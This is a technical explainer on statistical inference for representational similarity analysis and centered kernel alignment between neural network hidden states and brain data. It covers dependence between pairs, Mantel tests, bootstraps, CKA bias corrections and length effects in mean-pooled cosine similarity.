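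Schiekiera and colleagues report no p-values, standard errors or confidence intervals for the correlations. They did guard against overlap between pairs in a separate regression, which predicted hidden-state similarity from behaviour and the other references. They fitted it on pairs from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs among the remaining 1,000, so no noun appeared in both sets. Adding forced choice raised the share of explained variance by 0.022, and adding free association raised it by 0.002. Without an interval, readers can't tell whether the second gain differs from zero.

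### Why pairs are not independent observations

Each of the 5,000 nouns belongs to 4,999 pairs. If one noun has an unusual hidden state, the similarities of all its pairs shift together, so 500,000 pairs carry less information than 500,000 independent measurements would.

An extreme case shows how much less. Suppose that the similarity of items i and j in the first matrix is just the sum of two item effects, $S_{ij}=a_i+a_j$, and that in the second it is $T_{ij}=b_i+b_j$. An item with a large effect is then similar to everything. Measure the effects a and b from their own means, so that each set sums to zero. Multiplying out the products and adding them over all pairs gives

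$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i+a_j)(b_i+b_j)=(n-2)\sum_i a_i b_i$$

The sums of squares in the denominator of the correlation have the same factor, n - 2, so it cancels. The correlation over all pairs therefore exactly equals the correlation between a and b over the n items, so the pairs add no information beyond those items.

The standard error of a correlation between two unrelated lists of n independent values is about 1/√n, which is 0.014 for 5,000 nouns. Treating the 500,000 pairs as independent would give 0.0014, which is ten times too small. A correlation of 0.005 would then seem to be 3.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.0004), when it is about a third of a standard error away (p = 0.72).

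Most similarity matrices also contain variation that is specific to each pair. Let h_S and h_T be the shares of variance that item effects account for in the two matrices, and let m be the number of pairs sampled. If the matrices are unrelated and the items are independent, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(r)\approx\sqrt{\frac{h_S h_T}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

With 5,000 items and 500,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.007 if item effects account for half the variance in each matrix, and 0.003 if they account for a fifth. Sampling more pairs reduces only the second term, so beyond a certain point only adding items lowers the standard error.

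The true figure for Schiekiera and colleagues is probably well below 0.014, because subtracting the mean hidden state removes most of the tendency of some words to be similar to everything. But 0.014 is a safe upper limit for unrelated matrices, and even BERT's 0.11 is almost eight times as large, so chance does not explain any of the five average correlations.

The missing intervals matter more for small differences and small groups of words. The forced-choice correlation was 0.37 for the rarest third of the nouns, 0.44 for the middle third and 0.47 for the most common third. Each third has about 1,670 nouns. If we cautiously count nouns rather than pairs as the sample size, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.024, and the difference between two of them has one of about 0.035. The difference between the rarest and middle thirds is then two standard errors, and the difference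 between the middle and most common thirds is less than one. Forced choice also gave higher correlations than free association in 20 of 21 categories of meaning and an equal correlation in the other, words for quantities. That category's 71 nouns make 2,485 pairs, but the standard error could still be as large as 0.12.

### Shuffling item labels

A permutation test for two similarity matrices must account for the overlap between pairs. The standard one is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. As *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes, the test computes the observed score, then shuffles the item labels of one matrix at random and recomputes the score many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the observed one.

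Shuffling labels moves whole rows and columns together. If "cat" takes the place of "bus", all of its similarities move with it, so the shuffle changes the match between the matrices but not the structure within each one. *Identification of genes associated with complex traits by testing the genetic dissimilarity*, which applies the test to genetic data, explains that the test is designed this way because the entries of a distance matrix are not independent. Shuffling the pairs entry by entry would destroy that dependence and bring back the misleading standard error of 0.0014.

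The four words in the example can be ordered in 24 ways. Eight of these orderings match the two similar pairs in network B to the two similar pairs in network A, and all eight give a correlation of at least 0.94. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33. A standard one-sided test that treated the six pairs of words as independent would give 0.003. Both networks split the words into the same two groups, but four words can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a match would occur by chance a third of the time.

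Nili and colleagues put the bare minimum at seven items, because six items have only 720 possible orderings. Their software requires 20 items. With more items, researchers draw random shuffles instead of trying every ordering. They usually count the original ordering along with the shuffles, so 999 shuffles can give a p-value no smaller than 0.001.

Studies that compare networks with brains often use this permutation test. *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) correlates similarities in magnetic recordings of brain activity with those in text embeddings, shuffles the correspondence between samples and finds p < 0.001 for the full vocabulary of one dataset. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compares caption embeddings with brain responses and shuffles the image labels 1,000 times.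 In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), the items are neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and the test shuffles their labels.

A significant Mantel test is weak evidence for any particular account of a representation. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that even very different representations tend to correlate positively, because nearly identical inputs are similar in all of them. They advise comparing each model with alternatives and with the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise in the data would allow. For forced choice, FastText serves as an alternative, and forced choice's correlation with the hidden states is about twice as high as FastText's.

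The Mantel test cannot establish whether that difference is reliable. As Nili and colleagues explain, shuffling labels simulates unrelated matrices. To compare forced choice with free association, the null hypothesis must be that both are equally related to the hidden states, and shuffling labels does not simulate this.

The test also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them would have been equally likely. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map. With 50 locations and the strongest smoothness they tried, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave false positives in 25% to 40% of cases. With 200 locations, the rate reached 55%. Nearby locations had similar values of both variables, which produced chance matches between the matrices. Shuffling destroyed the smoothness, so the shuffled scores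 varied too little to show how common such matches were.

The partial Mantel test, a popular variant, adjusts for the distance between locations, but this barely reduced the problem. Guillot and Rousset still found a false-positive rate of 27.5% when they used the real positions and elevations of 196 sites from a disease survey in Cameroon.

Nearby tokens in a text, like nearby locations on a map, may be similar. If the hidden states of two networks both drift gradually from the start of a text to its end, a permutation test that shuffles individual tokens can make unrelated networks look related. The same problem can arise with sentences taken from a few long documents. Nouns placed one at a time in a fixed prompt have no order that could cause this problem.

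### Bootstrapping over items and models

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for an RSA correlation and can also compare two correlations. Each draw resamples the items, rebuilds both matrices, and recomputes the correlation. For a comparison, each draw computes both correlations on the same resampled items and records their difference.

Some items appear more than once in each draw. Schütt and colleagues leave out pairs that match an item with its own copy, because these pairs are perfectly similar in every representation and would inflate the correlation. With 20 items, they would make up about one pair in 20.

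Schiekiera and colleagues have released their behavioural data, so other researchers could resample the 5,000 nouns and compute a confidence interval for the difference between 0.43 and 0.18. The interval would estimate how much the difference might vary with another set of common English nouns and the same eight models.

A claim about language models in general must also account for uncertainty from the choice of models, which play the role of human subjects in neuroscience. The forced-choice correlation, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice prompt. With differences this large, the choice of models may well add more uncertainty than the choice of nouns.

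Schütt and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring variation between stimuli when comparing models. They simulated two models that were equally accurate over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set for each experiment. Tests that allowed only for variation between subjects wrongly declared one model better in up to 60% of experiments. The rate rose with the number of subjects, because adding subjects made the estimates more precise for an unrepresentative set of stimuli. Tests that resampled the stimuli kept the rate below 5%.

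Resampling subjects and stimuli together creates the opposite problem. The true variance of the result has three parts, from subjects, stimuli and measurement noise:

$$\sigma^2=\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

A bootstrap over both factors counts the noise three times. A bootstrap over one factor counts that factor's variance and the noise once each. Schütt and colleagues combine the three bootstrap variances so that the extra noise cancels:

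$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subj}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{stim}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

If the true parts are 1, 4 and 2, the total is 7. The separate bootstraps give 3 and 6, and the joint one gives 11, so the corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) - 11, or 7. In the simulations, the correction worked well with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

| Procedure | What it can establish | What the result generalises to |
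|---|---|---|
| Shuffling item labels | Whether two matrices are related at all | The models tested, with no allowance for the choice of models |
| Bootstrap over items | An interval for a correlation or a difference | New items of the same kind, in the same models |
| t-test over models | Whether a mean correlation or difference holds across models | New models, with the same items |
| Corrected bootstrap over both | An interval for a correlation or a difference | New items and new models |

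Eight models are too few for an ordinary bootstrap over models, which understates the variance in small samples. Schütt and colleagues recommend a t-test instead. Its 95% interval for eight models extends 2.36 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. A sign test is another option, and would give p = 0.008 if forced choice beat free association in all eight models. Both tests treat the models as independent draws from a wider population, which is doubtful because two of the eight come from Mistral and many language models learn from overlapping text.

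### Tokens from the same response

Hidden states can be just as strongly dependent before they are paired. One demonstration used more than 10,000 hidden states from layer 10 of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, covering every token of its responses to 50 MMLU questions. A logistic regression classifier identified which of the 50 responses a token came from with over 90% accuracy on tokens held out from training, compared with about 2% for guessing. A random forest classifier reached 65%.

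Tokens from one response therefore share recognisable features, which can invalidate a test that treats them as separate observations. For example, a researcher might train a classifier to predict from a single token whether the final answer will be correct. If every response has tokens in both the training and test sets, the classifier can identify the response and predict the label it learned for that response, without detecting anything about the model's confidence. Keeping all tokens from a response in the same set prevents this.

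A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information is lost. If each group contains k observations and a share ρ of the variance lies between groups, the effective sample size for estimating a mean is the number of observations divided by 1 + (k - 1)ρ. With 200 tokens per response and a tenth of the variance between responses, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. If all the variance lay between responses, they would be equivalent to 50.

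One valid approach computes one score per response and treats the responses as the sample. In an analysis of 20 chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), each chain had two matrices of estimated influence between its sentences. One came from changes in the model's predictions and the other from the readable text. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries. The correlation between the two matrices was positive in 18 of the 20 chains. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000.

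Pooling the entries of all 20 chains would have produced a tiny p-value even for an inconsistent pattern. If 11 chains had shown a positive relation and nine a negative one, the pooled test might have counted some 110,000 entries in favour and 90,000 against, which looks decisive. Counting each chain once, a split at least as uneven as 11 to nine happens 82% of the time when there is no relation.

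Permutation tests can also keep groups of samples intact. *Drivers of gut microbiome variation within and between groups*, a study of wild primates in Madagascar, used a Mantel test on data with repeated samples from the same animals and shuffled each animal's samples as a block. A study of hidden states could shuffle whole responses in the same way if it first cut them to equal length.

### Whether Pearson tests need normal data

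The Pearson correlation measures linear association whenever both variables have finite variance. The usual t-test and confidence interval also assume that the observations are independent and follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which the points form an elliptical cloud without extreme outliers.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much the second assumption matters. Some advise ignoring it except to check for outliers, citing simulations in which the test kept its nominal false-positive rate on non-normal data. Others object that those simulations covered only the special case where the two variables are drawn independently.

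The objection is mathematically correct. For n independent observations of two variables with a true correlation of zero, the variance of the sample correlation is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)\approx\frac{m_{22}}{n},\qquad m_{22}=E[X^2Y^2]$$

where X and Y have been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If X and Y are independent, m₂₂ is 1 whatever their distributions, and the usual test works in large samples. But two variables can be uncorrelated and still tend to take extreme values together, which makes m₂₂ larger. In a bivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a cloud with moderately heavy tails, m₂₂ is 2. A test at the 5% level then finds a correlation about 17% of the time, although the true correlation is zero.

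The effect is larger when researchers correlate two hidden states over their neurons. Neurons with a large variance tend to have large values in both states, even if the signs are unrelated. If the neurons vary independently around zero, m₂₂ equals the number of neurons divided by the effective dimension. For BERT-base, that is 768/50, or about 15, and the standard error is 0.14, whereas the usual formula gives 0.036. Shuffling the neurons does not correct the standard error, because it pairs high-variance neurons with low-variance ones, which brings m₂₂ back to about 1.

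Spearman correlation limits the influence of outliers and is easy to compute alongside Pearson as a check. However, it measures monotonic rather than linear association, and its standard test also assumes that the variables are independent under the null hypothesis. Critics of the relaxed view suggest a bootstrap, which has imperfect coverage but avoids the worst errors. For two similarity matrices, the bootstrap has to resample items, which also accounts for the dependence between pairs that share an item.

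## Centered kernel alignment and the number of inputs

Unrelated representations have an average RSA correlation of zero, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) has no such fixed baseline. With few items and many neurons, unrelated hidden states can reach a CKA of 0.8, and the same two layers tend to score higher on 500 items than on 5,000. Statisticians have derived corrections, but the right one depends on whether researchers sample only the items or also the neurons.

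### How CKA is computed

Let X hold the hidden states of n items in one layer, with one row per item and one column for each of its d_x neurons. Let Y hold the hidden states of the same items in another layer, with d_y neurons. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA (the version that nearly everyone uses) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

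Here ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY is, apart from a constant factor, the covariance over items between one neuron in the first layer and one in the second. The numerator therefore adds the squared covariances of all d_x × d_y pairs of neurons, and the denominator uses the corresponding sums within each layer. If each layer had only one neuron, CKA would be the square of the Pearson correlation between the two neurons.

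Comparing items instead of neurons gives the same number. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of dot products between centred hidden states. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables written out as lists. CKA is thus a close relative of RSA, but it uses dot products where RSA mostly uses cosines or correlations, so items far from the mean count for more. It also keeps the diagonal, where each item meets itself. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, point out that the centred tables contain the same information as a form of RSA based on squared Euclidean distances.

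Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that centered kernel alignment is identical to the RV coefficient when the data are centred. Statisticians have used the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

### What CKA ignores

Rotating a network's hidden states does not change their centered kernel alignment (CKA) with another network's, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged. Rescaling them all by the same factor does not change CKA either, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. Centering also removes any vector added to every hidden state.

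Other linear transformations do change the score. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a second layer is a copy in which one neuron's values are ten times as large. The CKA between the two layers is 0.71, whereas canonical correlation analysis would give a perfect 1. CKA is lower because the enlarged neuron dominates the second layer's table of dot products but not the first's. For the same reason, CKA mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance and may barely change when smaller ones are lost.

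Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who brought CKA into neural network research in 2019, chose this sensitivity deliberately. They found that CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, which several older measures could not do.

A CKA below 1 does not show that two networks compute different functions, because rescaling neurons can lower CKA without changing a network's outputs. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, multiplied each neuron in three image classifiers by its own random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the other weights to keep the outputs the same. A bias-corrected version of CKA averaged 0.90 to 0.94 between the last hidden layer of each network and that of its rescaled copies.

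### Why unrelated hidden states do not score zero

Take two unrelated neurons, each with variance 1. Their covariance in a sample of n items averages zero, but any one sample will show a small positive or negative value, and the square of that value averages 1/(n - 1). CKA adds up the squares, which cannot cancel. If C is the matrix of sample covariances between the neurons of the two layers, its total averages

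$$E\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent layers whose neurons all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each layer.

The denominator needs the same sum within a single layer. For Gaussian data with d neurons, the d squared variances average 1 + 2/(n - 1) each, and the d(d - 1) squared covariances between different neurons average 1/(n - 1) each. Together they make

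$$d\left(1+\frac{2}{n-1}\right)+\frac{d(d-1)}{n-1}=\frac{d(n+d)}{n-1}$$

If both layers have d neurons, dividing the first total by the second gives the null baseline:

$$E[\mathrm{CKA}]\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The result is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. For layers of different widths, the baseline is the geometric mean of d_x/(n + d_x) and d_y/(n + d_y).

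With 1,024 items and two layers of 4,096 neurons each, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the 16.8 million pairs of neurons contribute about 16,400 to the numerator by chance alone. The denominator is about 20,500, so the baseline is 4,096/5,120, or 0.80. With 25,000 items and 2,048 neurons per layer, the baseline is 2,048/27,048, or 0.08.

In thousands of evenly used dimensions, independent hidden states have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each layer's table of dot products therefore has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Because each input resembles only itself in both layers, the two tables have the same pattern, which raises the CKA score.

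Real layers use their dimensions unevenly, which lowers the baseline. If the variances along the principal directions are λ_i, then (Σλ_i)² takes the place of d² in the numerator, and the denominator becomes proportional to nΣλ_i² + (Σλ_i)². Dividing both by Σλ_i² gives the same formula with the effective dimension in place of d:

$$E[\mathrm{CKA}]\approx\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n+d_{\text{eff}}}$$

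| Effective dimension of both layers | 100 items | 1,024 items | 25,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The formula needs the true effective dimension, which small samples understate. A slightly different formula avoids this problem. If D_x and D_y are the effective dimensions measured in the sample itself, the average CKA over all possible shuffles of the items is exactly

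$$\frac{\sqrt{D_x D_y}}{n-1}$$

whatever the distribution of the data. Two layers with 64 equal variances and a measured effective dimension of 51 over 256 items have a baseline of 51/255, or 0.20. The formula with the true value, 64/(256 + 64), also gives 0.20. Researchers can therefore calculate the baseline of a published CKA score from two numbers per layer that are cheap to report.

The bias remains when the layers really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two Gaussian layers in which each neuron has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other layer and is unrelated to the rest. The true CKA, over infinitely many items, is ρ². They prove that for any fixed number of items the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, even if ρ is small. The calculation used for the null baseline also covers finite widths in this example:

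$$E[\mathrm{CKA}]\approx\frac{n\rho^2+d}{n+d}$$

This is a weighted average of the true value and 1, with weights n and d. With 1,024 items (n) and 4,096 neurons (d), a true CKA of 0.25 becomes 0.85 and a true CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.90. True values from 0 to 1 end up between 0.80 and 1, so a real difference of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05.

Uncorrected scores are therefore hard to compare across models of different widths, because a pair of models can score higher just by being wider. Comparisons between sets of items have the same problem when the sets differ in size, because the smaller set has the higher baseline. Usama and Chang, for instance, compared CKA on hard and easy reasoning problems. Such a comparison needs either the same number of problems in each set or a corrected score.

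### Correcting for sampled items

Biologists ran into this bias before interpretability researchers did. Gene-activity studies measure thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* (Yao, Zhang and Zou, 2020) reports that Smilde and colleagues found high RV coefficients in almost every comparison they made. Smilde and colleagues derived nearly the same baseline as above, with n + 1 in place of n, and proposed a modified coefficient that leaves out the diagonals of the two tables.

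Leaving out the diagonals removes most of the bias but not all of it, because each item also contributes to the mean that centring subtracts. Le Song and colleagues derived an exact correction for the numerator of CKA, known as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Start with the tables of dot products before centring and set their diagonals to zero. If K̃ and L̃ are the resulting tables and **1** is a column of ones, the estimator is

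$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

The first term sums the products of matching entries in the two tables over pairs of different items. The other two terms centre the tables using their totals and row sums. The estimator is an average over sets of four different items, so it never compares an item with itself. Its expected value is exactly zero when the layers are unrelated.

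Debiased CKA uses this estimator for the numerator and for both parts of the denominator. Identical layers still score 1, but unrelated layers now score slightly below zero about as often as slightly above. Kornblith and colleagues recommended the correction in an updated version of their paper, but uncorrected scores kept appearing, especially in comparisons between networks and brains. This prompted Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) to write *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

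Murphy and colleagues first compared a fixed 1,024-by-1,024 table of random numbers with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. The formula for unequal widths gives a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA stayed at zero.

They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. The functional MRI (fMRI) data came from three people and 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data came from three people and 1,854 images. For each comparison, they also computed CKA after shuffling the brain responses, pairing each image with the response to a different image.

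Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired fMRI data than for shuffled data, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. It showed a small positive similarity for correctly paired fMRI data and none for MEG. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

Differences in the size of brain regions can hide this pattern. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels (the small volumes that fMRI measures) on average, and a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had 112. If voxels varied independently, chance CKA with the same network layer would be about twice as high for the visual cortex as for the face-selective region.

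Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain responses and random numbers gave different uncorrected CKA scores, and they suggest that uncorrected CKA is partly sensitive to the general structure of brain data. A difference in effective dimension is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't require any resemblance between brain and network. Their random data matched each voxel's mean and standard deviation but not the correlations between voxels, so it had a higher effective dimension than real responses and therefore a different baseline.

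Debiased CKA between unrelated layers still varies by chance around zero. Centring removes the item effects that made RSA correlations so uncertain, so if the items are independent, different pairs of items contribute uncorrelated errors. With n(n - 1)/2 pairs, the standard deviation is about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,024 items, whatever the width of the layers. When the layers are related, the error generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

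Armenta's study of rescaled networks is a good example of checking such a score. The main comparison used 25,000 images and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. At that size the uncorrected baseline is at most 0.08, and the bias would have raised a true CKA of 0.90 by less than 0.01. Armenta used the debiased estimator anyway and added two controls, both on a smaller set of 2,048 images:

- The shuffled-pair control matched each image's hidden state with the state for a different image. Debiased CKA was between 0.00002 and 0.0005 in the three networks.
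- The random-network control compared each trained network with an untrained one of the same design. Debiased CKA was between 0.01 and 0.06.

The smaller sample makes the first control more demanding, because an uncorrected score would have been about 0.5 with 2,048 images and 2,048 evenly used neurons. Armenta reports the controls without intervals or p-values, but the chance standard deviation for 2,048 items is 0.0007, and all three shuffled scores lie within it. The scores for untrained networks are well above chance because even random weights preserve some information about which images are alike, though far too little to explain a CKA of 0.90.

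In the same controls, Bures similarity, which also runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.26 and 0.29 for shuffled pairs. Armenta therefore warns that the values of 0.48 to 0.60 found between different architectures are only about twice what mismatched images produce.

### When the neurons are also a sample

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low when only a small fraction of the neurons is recorded, as when an electrode array records a few hundred of the millions of neurons in a brain area.

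The error comes from the denominator, which compares each recorded neuron with every recorded neuron in the same population, including itself. A neuron always covaries perfectly with itself. In a small sample, these self-comparisons make up a large share of the total and inflate it. The numerator compares neurons from two separate populations, so it is not inflated, and the score comes out too low.

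Suppose a population has effective dimension γ and the researcher records Q of its neurons. Its shrinkage factor is s = Q/(Q + γ - 1), and debiased CKA between populations a and b is on average about

$$\text{true CKA}\times\sqrt{s_a\,s_b}$$

The formula assumes that all neurons have the same variance and that the sampling noise in each part of CKA is small. Chun and colleagues tested it on simulated populations with a true CKA of 1. With 300 dimensions and 200 recorded neurons in each population, the formula gives 0.40. Adding more images does not bring this value closer to 1, because the missing information is about neurons.

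Their estimator leaves out every term in which the same neuron appears twice, as Song's leaves out repeated items. In the simulations, it recovered the true value of 1 even with few neurons. Some bias remained because dividing and taking a square root introduce bias even when the original estimates are unbiased, but it was much smaller than the bias from sampling neurons.

At first sight the two corrections contradict each other, since one lowers CKA and the other raises it. Xiong and colleagues give an example that resolves this. Fill two tables of 1,024 items and 4,096 neurons with independent random numbers. Their uncorrected CKA is about 0.80, and this is either too high or too low depending on what the tables represent:

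- If the 4,096 neurons are all there is, the two layers are unrelated. The true CKA is 0, and the score is 0.80 too high.
- If the neurons are a sample from two endless populations, every item would turn out to be equally distinct from every other item in both. The two populations have the same table of dot products, so the true CKA is 1, and the score is 0.20 too low.

The data are the same in both cases. Only the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate differs.

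All of a language model's neurons are available, so a study that records a whole layer needs to correct only for the sampling of inputs. Correcting for the sampling of neurons as well would estimate the similarity of two hypothetical, infinitely wide layers, which researchers seldom want to know. Both corrections matter in comparisons between brains. A comparison between a language model and a brain needs the neuron correction only for the brain. A study that stores a random subset of a model's neurons to save space also needs the neuron correction for that model.

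### Centered kernel distance

No refinement of these estimators can remove the bias of CKA entirely. Xiong and colleagues prove this with a simple family of examples. Every neuron in population A responds to the inputs in the same way, following a curve φ₁. Each neuron in population B follows φ₁ with probability p and otherwise follows an unrelated curve, φ₂. The true CKA is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

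which is 0.71 when half of B's neurons follow φ₁. The only information the data contain about p is how many of B's recorded neurons follow φ₁, and this number has a binomial distribution. The average of any estimator is therefore a polynomial in p. The true CKA is not a polynomial because of the square root in its denominator, so no estimator can have the right average for every p.

The proof relies on sampling neurons. Even when every neuron is observed, debiased CKA keeps a small bias because it is a ratio of estimates, but this bias disappears as inputs are added.

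The authors propose studying a related quantity, the centered kernel distance (CKD). Divide each centred table of dot products by its number of neurons, and let ⟨K, L⟩ be the average product of matching entries over pairs of independently drawn items. Then

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle L,L\rangle-2\langle K,L\rangle$$

CKA combines the same three terms as a ratio, ⟨K, L⟩/√(⟨K, K⟩⟨L, L⟩). Unlike a sum, a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues use Song's estimator for the term that compares the two systems and the neuron-corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues for the terms that compare a system with itself. For language models with every neuron observed, Song's estimator is enough for all three terms.

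They also prove a limit on the estimate's variance. With M items and N_X and N_Y sampled neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\right)\le C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\right)$$

where C depends on how extreme the activations are. The rate does not depend on the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. This is unusual. To estimate how a single neuron responds across all natural images, for example, the number of images required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The constant C could still be large for language models, whose rogue dimensions take extreme values.

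The bound also shows whether extra images or extra neurons are more useful. With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each of two brains, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many images lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling the neurons lowers it to 0.011. The paper recommends keeping the numbers of items and neurons roughly equal if both are equally expensive to collect.

In tests on random networks, trained image classifiers and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the variance of CKD followed the predicted pattern. The variance of CKA depended on the numbers of items and neurons differently in each setting. CKD was also better than CKA at reproducing, from small samples, the full-data similarity ranking of pairs among four networks and six brain recordings.

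CKD has no fixed value for unrelated systems and depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in a network quadruples its dot products, so the squared distance between the original and the doubled copy is (4 - 1)²⟨K, K⟩ = 9⟨K, K⟩. The squared distance between two unrelated networks at the original scale is only 2⟨K, K⟩. Hidden states often differ in size between layers and models, and rescaling them first would bring back the division that makes CKA biased. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is a better measure in general.

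The second limit is that the recommended bootstrap, which resamples items and neurons together, is meant for clearly different systems. When the true distance is at or near zero, the main source of variation, the term CKD² × ε, vanishes. The remaining variation follows a different distribution, which an ordinary bootstrap does not reproduce, and the estimated squared distance can be negative. Testing whether two systems are identical therefore requires another method, such as a permutation test. To fit this null hypothesis, the test would randomly reassign the sampled neurons between the two systems instead of shuffling items.

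## How sequence length changes the cosine between averaged hidden states

Mean pooling averages a text's hidden states over its tokens. The result has the same number of entries for any text, so cosine similarity can compare texts of different lengths. But an average over many tokens is less noisy than an average over a few, which tends to raise its cosine with every other text from the same layer. A difference in cosine caused by length can therefore be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

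### Why longer texts look more alike

Mitra and Kumar (2026) derive the effect in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. They treat each token's hidden state as the layer's mean μ plus independent noise with total variance S. Averaging n tokens leaves μ intact, but the noise partly cancels and its variance falls to S/n. The squared length of the average is then about ‖μ‖² + S/n, while the dot product of two unrelated averages is still about ‖μ‖². For texts of m and n tokens, this gives

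$$E[\cos]\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+S/m\right)\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2+S/n\right)}}$$

which rises with both m and n. With one token each, it reduces to the earlier formula for a shared mean direction.

Suppose the shared mean has length 10 and each of 4,096 neurons has noise with variance 1, so ‖μ‖² is 100 and S is 4,096. The squared length of the average is then about 141 for 100 tokens and about 182 for 50 tokens.

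| Tokens in the two texts | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.02 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.55 |
| 100 and 50 | 0.62 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.96 |

These texts share only the layer's mean. At 100 tokens, the cosine for an individual pair would differ from its expected value by less than 0.01, so even a modest difference in length would change the cosine more than chance would.

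Mitra and Kumar use the same mean and noise in a simulation, but their derivation assumes that the shared mean is much longer than the noise. In the simulation, the noise has a length of 64 and the mean has a length of 10. This mismatch matters because the size of the effect depends on the ratio S/‖μ‖². For texts of equal length, cosine is most sensitive to length when n is close to this ratio, which is 41 in the simulation. In the middle layers of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, which implies a ratio of only 0.67. The expected cosine would then be 0.993 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.990 for texts of 100 and 50 tokens. This difference is tiny, but it can account for much of the variation if every pair in a study has a cosine of about 0.99.

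### Tokens that share a topic

The tokens of a real text are not independent, because they share a topic and a style. If a tenth of the noise variance is common to all tokens in a text, averaging cannot remove that tenth. In the example above, this lowers the expected cosine for two unrelated texts of 100 tokens from 0.71 to 0.18. Shortening one of them to 50 tokens then lowers the cosine by 0.006, compared with 0.09 when the tokens are independent.

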